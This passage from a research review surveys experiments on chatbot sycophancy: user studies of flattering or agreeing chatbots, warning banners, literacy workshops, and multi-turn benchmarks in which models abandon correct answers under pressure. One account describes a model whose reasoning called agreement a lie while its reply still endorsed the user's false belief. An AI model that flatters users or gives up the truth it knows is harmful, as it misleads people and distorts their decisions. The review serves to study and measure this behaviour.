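| 1,183 | Political issues, with the chatbot's use of facts also varied | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini |

Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, and others to one instructed to question those views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The first two experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions.

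The researchers had one kind of chatbot take the user's side, whatever it was, and another kind oppose it. The agreeing chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeing ones did the opposite. People preferred the agreeing chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeing ones highly biased. Since both kinds were slanted, people seem to have judged bias largely by whether a chatbot agreed with them.

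Psychologists have found a similar pattern in how people judge the news. In a 1985 study, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. An even-handed chatbot may likewise seem unfair to a user with strong views.

People can usually recognise when a chatbot agrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to agree or disagree with them. When researchers then asked which it had mostly done, most participants answered correctly, although the chatbots' respectful tone may have led some to overlook disagreement. Users who miss sycophancy therefore usually know that the chatbot agreed with them, but don't know that it would also have agreed with the opposite view.

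In their last experiment, Rathje and colleagues also tested which part of an agreeable conversation changes people's minds. Some of the chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. It was mainly the one-sided facts that made opinions more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who is on guard against praise may therefore miss that the facts are one-sided, as Sun and Wang's results on neutral agreement also suggest.

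It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The shifts came from chatbots that the researchers had told to take the user's side or oppose it.

### A spoken argument about feminism

A chatbot can also praise a user while arguing against her. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and a fourth recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told another to maintain that it had gone too far, and gave the third no position. They did not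 instruct any version to persuade.

All three versions changed people's opinions. Compared with the group that had no AI, the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points toward its position, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points toward its own. The version without a position moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

The researchers then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate whether the chatbot had been sycophantic in each transcript. Their definition was broad and included disagreeing so gently that the user's opinion went effectively unchallenged. By that standard, the chatbot was sycophantic in 98% of conversations when it had no assigned position and in about 87% when it had one. For example, it might praise a user's insight and then introduce statistics against the user's view.

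Participants' ratings suggest that they couldn't reliably tell when the chatbot was persuading them and when it was merely agreeing, though the researchers didn't ask them to distinguish the two. People whose chatbot had been sycophantic felt that it shared more of their views and found it more persuasive, yet sycophancy was not associated with how far their opinions moved. People also found the chatbots about equally persuasive whichever position the chatbot took, even though the "not far enough" version moved opinions about two and a half times as far as the "too far" version. How persuasive people found a conversation was therefore a poor guide to how much it had changed their opinions.

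The evidence that sycophancy changed no minds is weak. If the three groups were of similar size, only about one conversation in 11 was not sycophantic, which leaves little to compare with. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of sycophancy runs from about −0.54 to +0.44 points, so sycophancy could have had as large an effect as the "too far" instructions did. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random. The chatbot may have been more openly supportive of people whose views already matched its own, and those people would have felt more aligned with it anyway.

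### A chatbot that agreed too openly

The clearest case of users noticing sycophancy comes from an older and smaller experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024). In it, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, could consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Consulting the chatbot was required only on the first question. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version customised to agree with whatever they believed. In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

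The participants' explanations are more informative than these totals because they show that some participants noticed the sycophancy without being told the correct answers. Carro told half of each group the answers as they went along. Among those in the sycophantic chatbot's group who were not told, 16 used the chatbot and followed it throughout. Fifteen of these 16 said its replies were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

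They also kept following the chatbot, but this may not be a contradiction. When a chatbot repeats a user's own guess, she would keep her original answer whether she trusted the reply or ignored it. "Following" is therefore a doubtful measure of trust in this experiment, although people who stopped consulting the chatbot had clearly lost interest in it.

These people may have noticed what most of the students missed because the chatbot's agreement was, as Carro acknowledges, highly exaggerated. The set-up may also have alerted them. Participants had to type in a prescribed prompt, and many blamed that prompt or the customised chatbot for the odd behaviour. Some said they would use a chatbot again if the instructions didn't ask it to consider the user's beliefs. Anyone who asks a quiz question also wants an independent answer, so a chatbot that repeats the user's own guess has plainly failed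 to help.

Carro excluded 70 of the 170 participants, either because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. Only the group using the sycophantic chatbot could lose people for the second reason, so the exclusions may have made the two groups less comparable. On the trust questionnaire, the fall in trust was statistically significant only among people who learned the correct answers (p = 0.0016, compared with p = 0.26 for the others), although Carro concludes that sycophancy lowered trust in both cases. People may have lost trust as much because they saw that the chatbot was wrong as because they saw that it agreed with them.

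### Sycophantic advice that helped

People who miss the sycophancy don't necessarily make worse decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the sycophantic chatbot brought opposing decisions closer together and also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. People who talked to the default chatbot did 0.12 standard deviations better on these tasks than those who decided alone. The effect was small, but in the opposite direction from the one in the debugging study.

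The default chatbot's advice was slanted but still informative. People who leaned opposite ways moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. People also became more confident that they had chosen well and, where the researchers could check, slightly more accurate. Cheng et al. and Rathje et al., by contrast, treat growing certainty after a sycophantic conversation as a harm.

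The experiment also gives some indirect evidence about whether users notice sycophancy. Each participant completed ten tasks, using the default chatbot for three or four, a more sycophantic version for another three or four, and no chatbot for the rest. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed in sycophancy. After each conversation, they rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on that choice for a small random share of participants.

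Across roughly 10,000 conversations, people on average found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less keen to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10). These ratings don't show that people recognised the sycophancy. The more sycophantic version raised fewer opposing arguments, and a participant could have found it less useful for that reason without wondering whether it was flattering her.

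These ratings seem to conflict with the live-chat experiment, in which people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but the two experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of sycophancy with an unusually large one. Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models given the same opening messages. People may like agreement up to roughly the level that ordinary chatbots provide, and find more than that unhelpful.

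### Why people notice in some experiments and not in others

None of these experiments measured noticing directly by asking people to tell sycophantic conversations from others. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest, because their participants had several conversations of each kind, but the researchers collected ratings instead. The results in the table are therefore only indirect evidence about whether users notice sycophancy, and the experiments differ from one another in several ways.

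| Experiment | How the chatbot was sycophantic | What users could check | Versions each person used | How users reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Went along with mistaken ideas | Whether the program improved | Two | 7 of 24 described it |
| Cheng and colleagues | Took the user's side in a quarrel | Nothing | One | Trusted it more |
| Rathje and colleagues | Affirmed political views | Some of the facts, later | One | Considered it unbiased |
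| Frantzi and colleagues | Praised users and softened disagreement | Some of the facts, later | One | Found it more persuasive |
| Carro | Repeated the user's guess | The answers, for half the users | One | 12 of 16 in one subgroup said it agreed too readily |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Favoured arguments for the user's leaning | Little during the task | Two | Rated extra sycophancy less useful |

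Whether users notice sycophancy seems to depend most on how openly the chatbot agrees. Carro's participants could see that the chatbot was repeating their own guesses. In the other experiments, the chatbot added explanations, facts or sympathy to its agreement, which users could easily mistake for independent reasons.

Naveed and Fain's tests suggest why people may miss even strong sycophancy. Their mildly and strongly sycophantic chatbots both validated users in 94% of replies to a set of personal and social questions, compared with 78% for the default version. The strong version accepted the user's assumptions without questioning them more often, in 72% of replies, compared with 59% for the mild version and 50% for the default. When a chatbot simply accepts an assumption, there is no flattering phrase for the user to spot. Users in the study gave all three versions similar ratings.

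Being able to check the result helped users less than one might expect. Bo and colleagues' students could see their program's scores and sensed that one session had gone better than the other, but a poor score could be the fault of the chatbot, the question or the student. Carro's participants could more easily trace a mistake to the chatbot when they learned the correct answer, because the chatbot had just endorsed a wrong one. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about her sister may not find out for months whether it was good, and even then she won't know how different advice would have turned out.

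People who use two chatbots can compare them, but the comparison may not be fair if the tasks differ. The students had a different program to repair with each chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a new decision each time. Bo and colleagues' expert could usually tell which chatbot was more validating because both had answered the same question.

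## Experiments that warn users about sycophancy

Users who miss sycophancy on their own might notice it if warned. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic was much less likely to become certain of a falsehood, though some risk remained. Researchers have tried warning real people with banners, videos, lessons and live alerts. Any of these warnings can fail, because users may get no better at telling a sycophantic reply from a frank one, or may recognise the sycophancy and be swayed anyway.

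### Disclosure laws and four banners

Lawmakers have mostly favoured a simpler message, that the chatbot is a machine. California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors. New York Senate bill S9051B, from the 2025–2026 session, targets AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite both measures as reasons for testing whether labels work.

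Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. Its system prompt told it to see the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and continued: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
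- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference between each labelled group and the unlabelled one, as Cohen's d.

| Rating after the conversation | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
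| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The basic banner had no measurable effect on any outcome. That isn't surprising, because knowing that an adviser is a machine gives a user no particular reason to think it is biased in her favor. The two explicit warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but had no statistically significant effect on how people judged the conflict.

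Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change perceptions without reducing influence, but their preregistered test is less decisive. They set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and planned to call a label ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. Only two of the six comparisons clearly met this standard: the basic and impact banners' effects on willingness to repair the conflict. For belief in being right, the intervals for the explicit warnings extended to −0.19 and −0.20, so a small protective effect remains possible. Perceived objectivity fell hardly more than belief in being right, although only the first fall was significant. A larger experiment could show whether the two effects differ. With 4,000 people split evenly between a warning and no warning, the margin of error on each difference between the groups would be roughly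 0.06, compared with about 0.11 here.

It is also unclear how far the sycophantic chatbot moved people from their initial views, and so how much influence a warning could have removed. Participants rated how right they were only after the conversation, and everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot. Suppose a woman is already sure that she was right to leave her cousin off a guest list. If a banner persuades her to ignore the chatbot completely, she will still be sure. The earlier live-chat experiment doesn't settle this, because its comparison group talked to a chatbot that condemned them.

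The lower trust ratings may also reflect general wariness, since every participant used the sycophantic version. Researchers could test this by also showing the same banners with a franker chatbot. The neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) would be suitable, because it presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

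### Other ways of warning users

A warning might do more if it showed people how the chatbot treats other users. Watching it validate several strangers should suggest that it approves of people easily. But a user would still not see what it would have told the person she was arguing with, and she might decide that the strangers were right too.

People can detect sycophancy in other people's conversations, as Rehani and colleagues' readers did. If such readers flagged replies that the users themselves had not, subtle wording couldn't fully explain why the users missed them. But outside readers may also flag too much. Someone who reads "you were right to be upset" doesn't know the whole history of the quarrel, and the user might reasonably think the remark was fair.

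Another approach borrows from inoculation, the idea that people resist a manipulative tactic better if they learn about it first. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produce in political discussions.

### A warning that did reduce persuasion

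Warnings about chatbots can work in other circumstances. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found in two experiments with 3,208 Americans that a short warning paragraph cut a chatbot's influence by about half.

The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and was about housing policy. In the second, participants discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. People rated their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to the chatbot for at least three exchanges, and then rated them again. The chatbot was instructed to argue against their position, or in a random direction if their first rating was between 40 and 60. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

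Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points in the chatbot's direction. The warnings reduced this movement by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this did not significantly reduce the movement further.

The reduction of one half was small in absolute terms. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points rather than percentages, the warnings reduced movement by about 2 points out of 100. Some of the original 8.4 points of movement may not have been persuasion, because people who first choose an extreme answer tend to choose a milder one the second time. That would happen with or without a warning, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

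The one-paragraph warning probably worked here, when the banners did so little, because this chatbot was arguing against the user. Suppose a man opposes new flats on his street, and a chatbot gives him reasons to support them. A warning that it may be manipulating him gives him an excuse to dismiss arguments he already dislikes, whereas to heed a warning about sycophancy he would have to give up support that he welcomes.

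The experiments differ in other ways too, including the topics, the models and the length of the warnings. A better controlled test would give all users the same warning, then have the chatbot argue for the views of half of them and against the views of the rest. If the explanation is right, the warning should protect only the users whose views the chatbot argues against.

Being persuaded less doesn't necessarily mean that participants judged the arguments better. The political questions generally had reasonable arguments on both sides, so warned participants may have dismissed good arguments along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should try to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, so participants were probably not rejecting the technology altogether. Orchinik and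 Rand did not test whether people could tell a manipulative chatbot from a balanced one.

### Alerts in the middle of a conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that depends on what the chatbot says, whereas a banner stays the same throughout. When the software detects any of five manipulative tactics, including sycophancy, an animated dog barks.

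The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. At ten points, hidden instructions told the chatbot to use one of the tactics. For sycophancy, it complimented the user's taste or instincts and then made a suggestion. Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative. There were five groups of 30:

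- The control group had no help.
- Two groups read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example.
- Two groups saw the dog's alerts. One could dismiss an alert, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

Four in five participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages. Across all groups, participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages, about 12 out of 300. The briefed groups flagged about 10% of all manipulative messages and the control group 3.7%, but differences this large across the five groups could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Telling people what to look for may therefore have helped a little, but most of the briefed participants still flagged nothing.

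Participants who could dismiss the alerts followed 53.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the control group. The clearest example was a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot gave a warmer description of the one with worse ratings and a higher price. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts. Participants who had to write a reply followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

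People with dismissable alerts didn't flag significantly more messages than the control group, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues take as a sign that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate. A simpler explanation is that participants may have seen no point in flagging a message when the alert's dog had already barked at it.

Judged against the script, the alert software caught about 87% of the manipulative messages in the dismissable group and raised false alarms on about 23% of the others. Its d′ of about 1.9 is much better than people usually achieve at spotting lies, but participants still got about four false alarms each. Some of the drop in compliance could therefore reflect general caution.

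Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that followed a compliment, the highest rate for any tactic. Accepting a museum visit after some praise isn't a mistake if the museum is worth seeing. The results are weak evidence about the effect of flattery because the experiment had no matching suggestions without praise.

### Lessons and workshops

Teaching takes longer than showing a banner but could give people skills that a warning doesn't. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the text didn't significantly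 reduce this over-reliance, but it did make students reject more of the correct recommendations.

A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school in which pupils practised checking a chatbot's answers and revising their own prompts. Two days later, 116 pupils, some of whom had not attended the workshop, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

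Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group, but used nearly as many of the good ones (74.4% and 79.2%). When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The workshop came closer to producing real discernment than the banners did. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test.

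The workshop did not cover sycophancy, and its lessons might not carry over. A pupil can see that a vague answer about photosynthesis is missing something by comparing it with the question on her worksheet, but that check may not expose a sycophantic reply, which usually does answer the question, in the way she hoped.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about sycophancy directly. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by importance in imagined survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing prompts. The other 32 were taught to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

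After users received the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was less likely to copy their wrong choices into the same places in its own ranking. The odds fell by about three-quarters relative to the change in the comparison group. But GPT-4o still included the wrong choices about as often, and users' final rankings were no more accurate. A user who has said the mirror belongs near the bottom can ask for criticism, but her ranking stays in the conversation and can still influence the reply. The study can't show whether a simple warning helps, because both groups received one.

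### Why a warning may change ratings but not minds

One explanation is that sycophancy influences people by making them feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this because their labels had no significant effect on how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that a warmer and more informal tone made no difference to the influence in the original conflict experiments. But users can also feel understood when a chatbot agrees with them in plain language, so the explanation could still hold if the feeling comes from agreement rather than warm wording. Researchers could test this with a chatbot that describes a user's feelings accurately but doesn't approve of what she did.

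Flattery can also influence people after they have dismissed it. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) studied compliments from marketers who obviously wanted to sell something. People discounted the compliments when they thought about them, but their favourable first reaction persisted alongside that judgment and had more effect on what they later did. The same may happen with chatbots, although a compliment from a shop is much simpler than eight turns of advice about a quarrel. If it does, warned users will probably seem sceptical when they have time to reflect, but be swayed by flattery when they decide quickly or some days later.

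Another possibility is that people believe the warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Sycophancy could strengthen this effect. Hedrih reports that in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on several desirable traits, and people who think more highly of themselves may be less willing to believe that flattery works on them. Researchers could ask warned users how much the chatbot would sway them and how much it would sway somebody else. They could also compare a general warning with a reply in which the same chatbot takes the other side in the user's own quarrel. If the third-person effect is the obstacle, that reply should work better than the general warning.

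A user may also think she earned the chatbot's praise. She has read in the banner that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong, but she doesn't think she is wrong, so she can rate it as less objective and keep her opinion without contradicting herself. To test this, researchers would need to record people's opinions before the conversation and include a group that never talks to a chatbot. If warned users end up more confident than that group, the praise has influenced them despite the warning, and if they end up equally confident, they have discounted it.

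Ibrahim and colleagues, citing Puppart and Aru, also suggest that a label may make users think they understand the system better than they do, which could lead them to rely on it more. The evidence doesn't fit this explanation well, because people who saw the explicit labels trusted the chatbot less, and Puppart and Aru's students became more likely to reject correct advice.

The influence may instead come from what the chatbot leaves out. In one of Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts shifted people's attitudes more than validation did. A warned user can ignore the compliments and still remember only arguments for her side. The explicit banners mention agreement and validation but not missing arguments. If these omissions are the main problem, adding the strongest opposing arguments to the warning should reduce the influence, but a sterner warning should not.

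## Studies of long conversations and repeated use

In most experiments so far, researchers fixed how agreeable the chatbot would be, and each participant used it for a few minutes. Real users may keep one conversation going for hours and come back for weeks. Over that time, the chatbot may become more agreeable, or the user may start to judge it differently even though it behaves the same. Researchers have mostly studied these two changes separately. They use simulated users to test whether models become more agreeable, while the main long experiment with real users kept the chatbot's instructions constant.

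### Pushing a model until it gives way

A typical multi-turn test begins with a question whose answer the researchers know. The model answers correctly, a simulated user disagrees, the model replies, and the user disagrees again. The researchers record whether the model abandons the correct answer and at which turn.

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with up to seven follow-ups. The user might ask whether the model was sure, criticise its answer, cite other people's opinions or state a wrong answer as fact. When the user criticised its answers, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% by the seventh follow-up. Under criticism, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 29% of the time after one follow-up, 6% after three and 5% after seven. Random guessing among the ten options would have scored 10%, so the criticism made the model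 less accurate than chance.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tests models' free-form answers over five turns. Its main score, Turn of Flip, is roughly the average turn at which a model first leaves the expected position, so a higher score is better. Another score, Number of Flip, counts how often the model changes sides. In some conversations, the model had to defend one side of a debate while the user repeated the same disagreement four times. In others, the user's question contained a stereotype or a false belief, which the user then defended with anecdotes and growing confidence.

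GPT-4o kept its position almost to the end of the debates, scoring 4.67 out of 5, but scored only 2.92 on false beliefs and 1.23 on stereotypes. The debates are the weakest test of honesty of the three because the researchers assigned the model its position, so dropping it wouldn't necessarily mean abandoning a view that the model's evidence supports.

Counting flips also penalises models for changing position when the evidence justifies it. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, applied SYCON Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user gave good new evidence and the model should have changed its position. The scoring recorded a flip in 25 of them.

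### Current models and a more persistent user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to play the mistaken user, because a fixed script can't respond to the tested model's replies. For up to 25 turns, Claude read each reply, chose from 24 tactics and wrote a new argument. It also judged the replies, counting a collapse only when the tested model asserted the user's false belief as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations about false beliefs that had collapsed by each turn, including the 2–8% in which the model got the answer wrong at the start.

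| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The models resisted stereotypes better. Between 0% and 41% of the conversations about stereotypes had collapsed by turn 5, and between 20% and 62% by turn 25.

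Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and the table supports them. It doesn't show that models become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. The totals can only rise, because a conversation that has collapsed stays in the count. They would rise even if a model had the same small chance of collapsing at every turn. Among the GPT-5.6 Terra conversations that had not collapsed by turn 5, 27% collapsed in the next five turns. In each later block of five turns, only 11–17% of the remaining conversations did. The rate may have fallen because the questions most likely to cause a collapse had already dropped out, so these figures can't show whether the model itself was becoming more likely to collapse.

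The judge also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse). A falling score did not reliably predict a later collapse, and models sometimes recovered after a partial concession. A user therefore could not rely on softer wording as an early sign of collapse.

Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of four models, and it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. In its reasoning before that reply, it had identified agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply did not include one. These collapses were failures of honesty more than of knowledge, though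 someone who read only the replies could not have told the difference.

The collapse rates describe a model's limits better than its ordinary behaviour, because few people would argue for 25 messages that traffic lights weigh cars. Claude Sonnet 5's results may also be less reliable than the others, because it was arguing with itself and judging its own replies. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

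### Separating sympathy from giving way

A test can also mistakenly count kindness as sycophancy. Suppose a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants the chatbot to agree that he did it deliberately. An honest reply can acknowledge her frustration and still say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. Pulipaka and colleagues use one score for sycophancy, based on whether the model's judgments follow the evidence, and another for "calibrated validation", based on whether the model responds accurately and respectfully to what the user has shared.

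The study tested eight models from 2026 in conversations with five user messages and five replies. A simulated user pushed back, repeated a request or steered the discussion toward a preferred answer. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 targeted sycophancy and 110 targeted validation. With ordinary instructions, failure rates in the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared in 26% of the validation scenarios, while the other seven models failed no more than 5.5%.

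The researchers built two versions of each scenario. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This made the scenarios harder than a random selection would have been, so the results don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in daily use.

Giving way to pressure was the most common fault, appearing in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. Models also weighed evidence unevenly in 18% and gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%. None of the models failed to update when the user supplied good evidence.

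When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, but its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth brought sycophancy failures to 25% and validation failures to about 1%. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. But the results show that a model can become much less sycophantic without losing warmth.

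### Whether newer models drift less

Newer models seem to handle the scripted follow-ups in older tests fairly well. When Tang and colleagues ran SYCON Bench's fixed follow-ups on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it endorsed 20% of the false beliefs by turn 5, compared with 50% when the simulated user adapted its arguments. A company could therefore improve its score on an older test while its model remained easy to wear down. DeepSeek-v3 scored 2.88 out of 5 on false beliefs in the original test, but Hong and colleagues counted any failure to correct the user, a much looser standard for failure than endorsing the falsehood, so the two results can't show how much DeepSeek's models improved.

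A recent release date doesn't guarantee low sycophancy. Google and OpenAI published the documents describing Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra a day apart in September 2026, but Gemini failed 64% of the sycophancy scenarios in *FIGS* and GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. Conlon and Schwardmann found no substantial trend toward more agreement or flattery across successive models, but they compared replies to opening messages, which can't show drift within a conversation. Testing whether newer models drift less would require running the same long conversations, with the same scoring, on older and newer models.

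### Agreement without pressure

The café owner whose chatbot warned her about the rent never argues with it but keeps talking about her plans. If its warnings weaken anyway, that is a different process from giving in to an objection, and pressure tests don't measure it.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, over ten turns of rebuttals, models became significantly more likely to adopt the user's view in a debate. In a second task, they increasingly favored what the user wanted at that moment over the user's long-term goal. Rebuttals full of the user's own experiences were especially effective. But each turn added another objection, so the repeated objections may explain these changes, and the length of the conversation alone may have had no effect.

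*FIGS* hints that models don't need much pushing to fail. Failure rates hardly differed between its easiest scenarios, which had trivial stakes and a user who accepted correction, and its hardest, which had serious stakes and a user who kept pressing. However, stakes and pressure rose together, so models may have been more careful when the stakes were high, which would hide an effect of the pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues also report that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply. This is limited evidence of drift because four of every five replies came after the first, so an even spread would put 80% of the failures there. The simulated users also needed time to bring in their arguments.

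Some evidence points more directly to an effect of the conversation itself. Bensen cites Jain and colleagues (2026) as finding that context from earlier interactions can increase sycophancy, whatever its content. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic found in 2025 that sycophancy built up over long real conversations with its Claude models. Real users sometimes push back, though, so these records mix the effect of pushback with the effect of the conversation itself. A cleaner test would be to ask a model the same question in a new conversation and again after forty friendly messages in which the user never disagreed with it.

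### Three weeks with a chatbot that stayed the same

To measure how users change, researchers need a chatbot whose behavior stays the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used one in a three-week experiment, published in May 2026 as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with a chatbot talked to it about every other day, for 12 sessions. At each session they chose a personal topic, often something unwise they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

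The sycophantic version supported the user's views, and the challenging one questioned them. Ordinary GPT-4o tends to agree, so for the neutral version the researchers used a second call to the model to remove validating language from each reply before the user saw it.

Over the three weeks, people using either the sycophantic or the neutral version of the chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. The increases were small, but the sycophantic group's ratings started higher and rose faster. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations and its instructions never changed, so the users must have changed. They may have grown used to the chatbot, or learned to describe their problems in ways that drew better replies. Since the neutral group's ratings rose too, sycophancy can't explain all of the increase.

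Feeling understood was the only session rating that rose. People's certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly, and it did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. In the simulations, by contrast, repeated approval produced near-certainty. The results may differ because participants moved between topics, so they probably didn't receive twelve approvals of the same belief.

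The researchers also found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favorably people compared themselves with the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots made people rate themselves more favorably in such comparisons. If single conversations do have that effect, it did not visibly build up in this study.

Sycophancy did affect where people wanted to go for advice. Both groups preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 compared with 5.70), though it spent no less time with other people.

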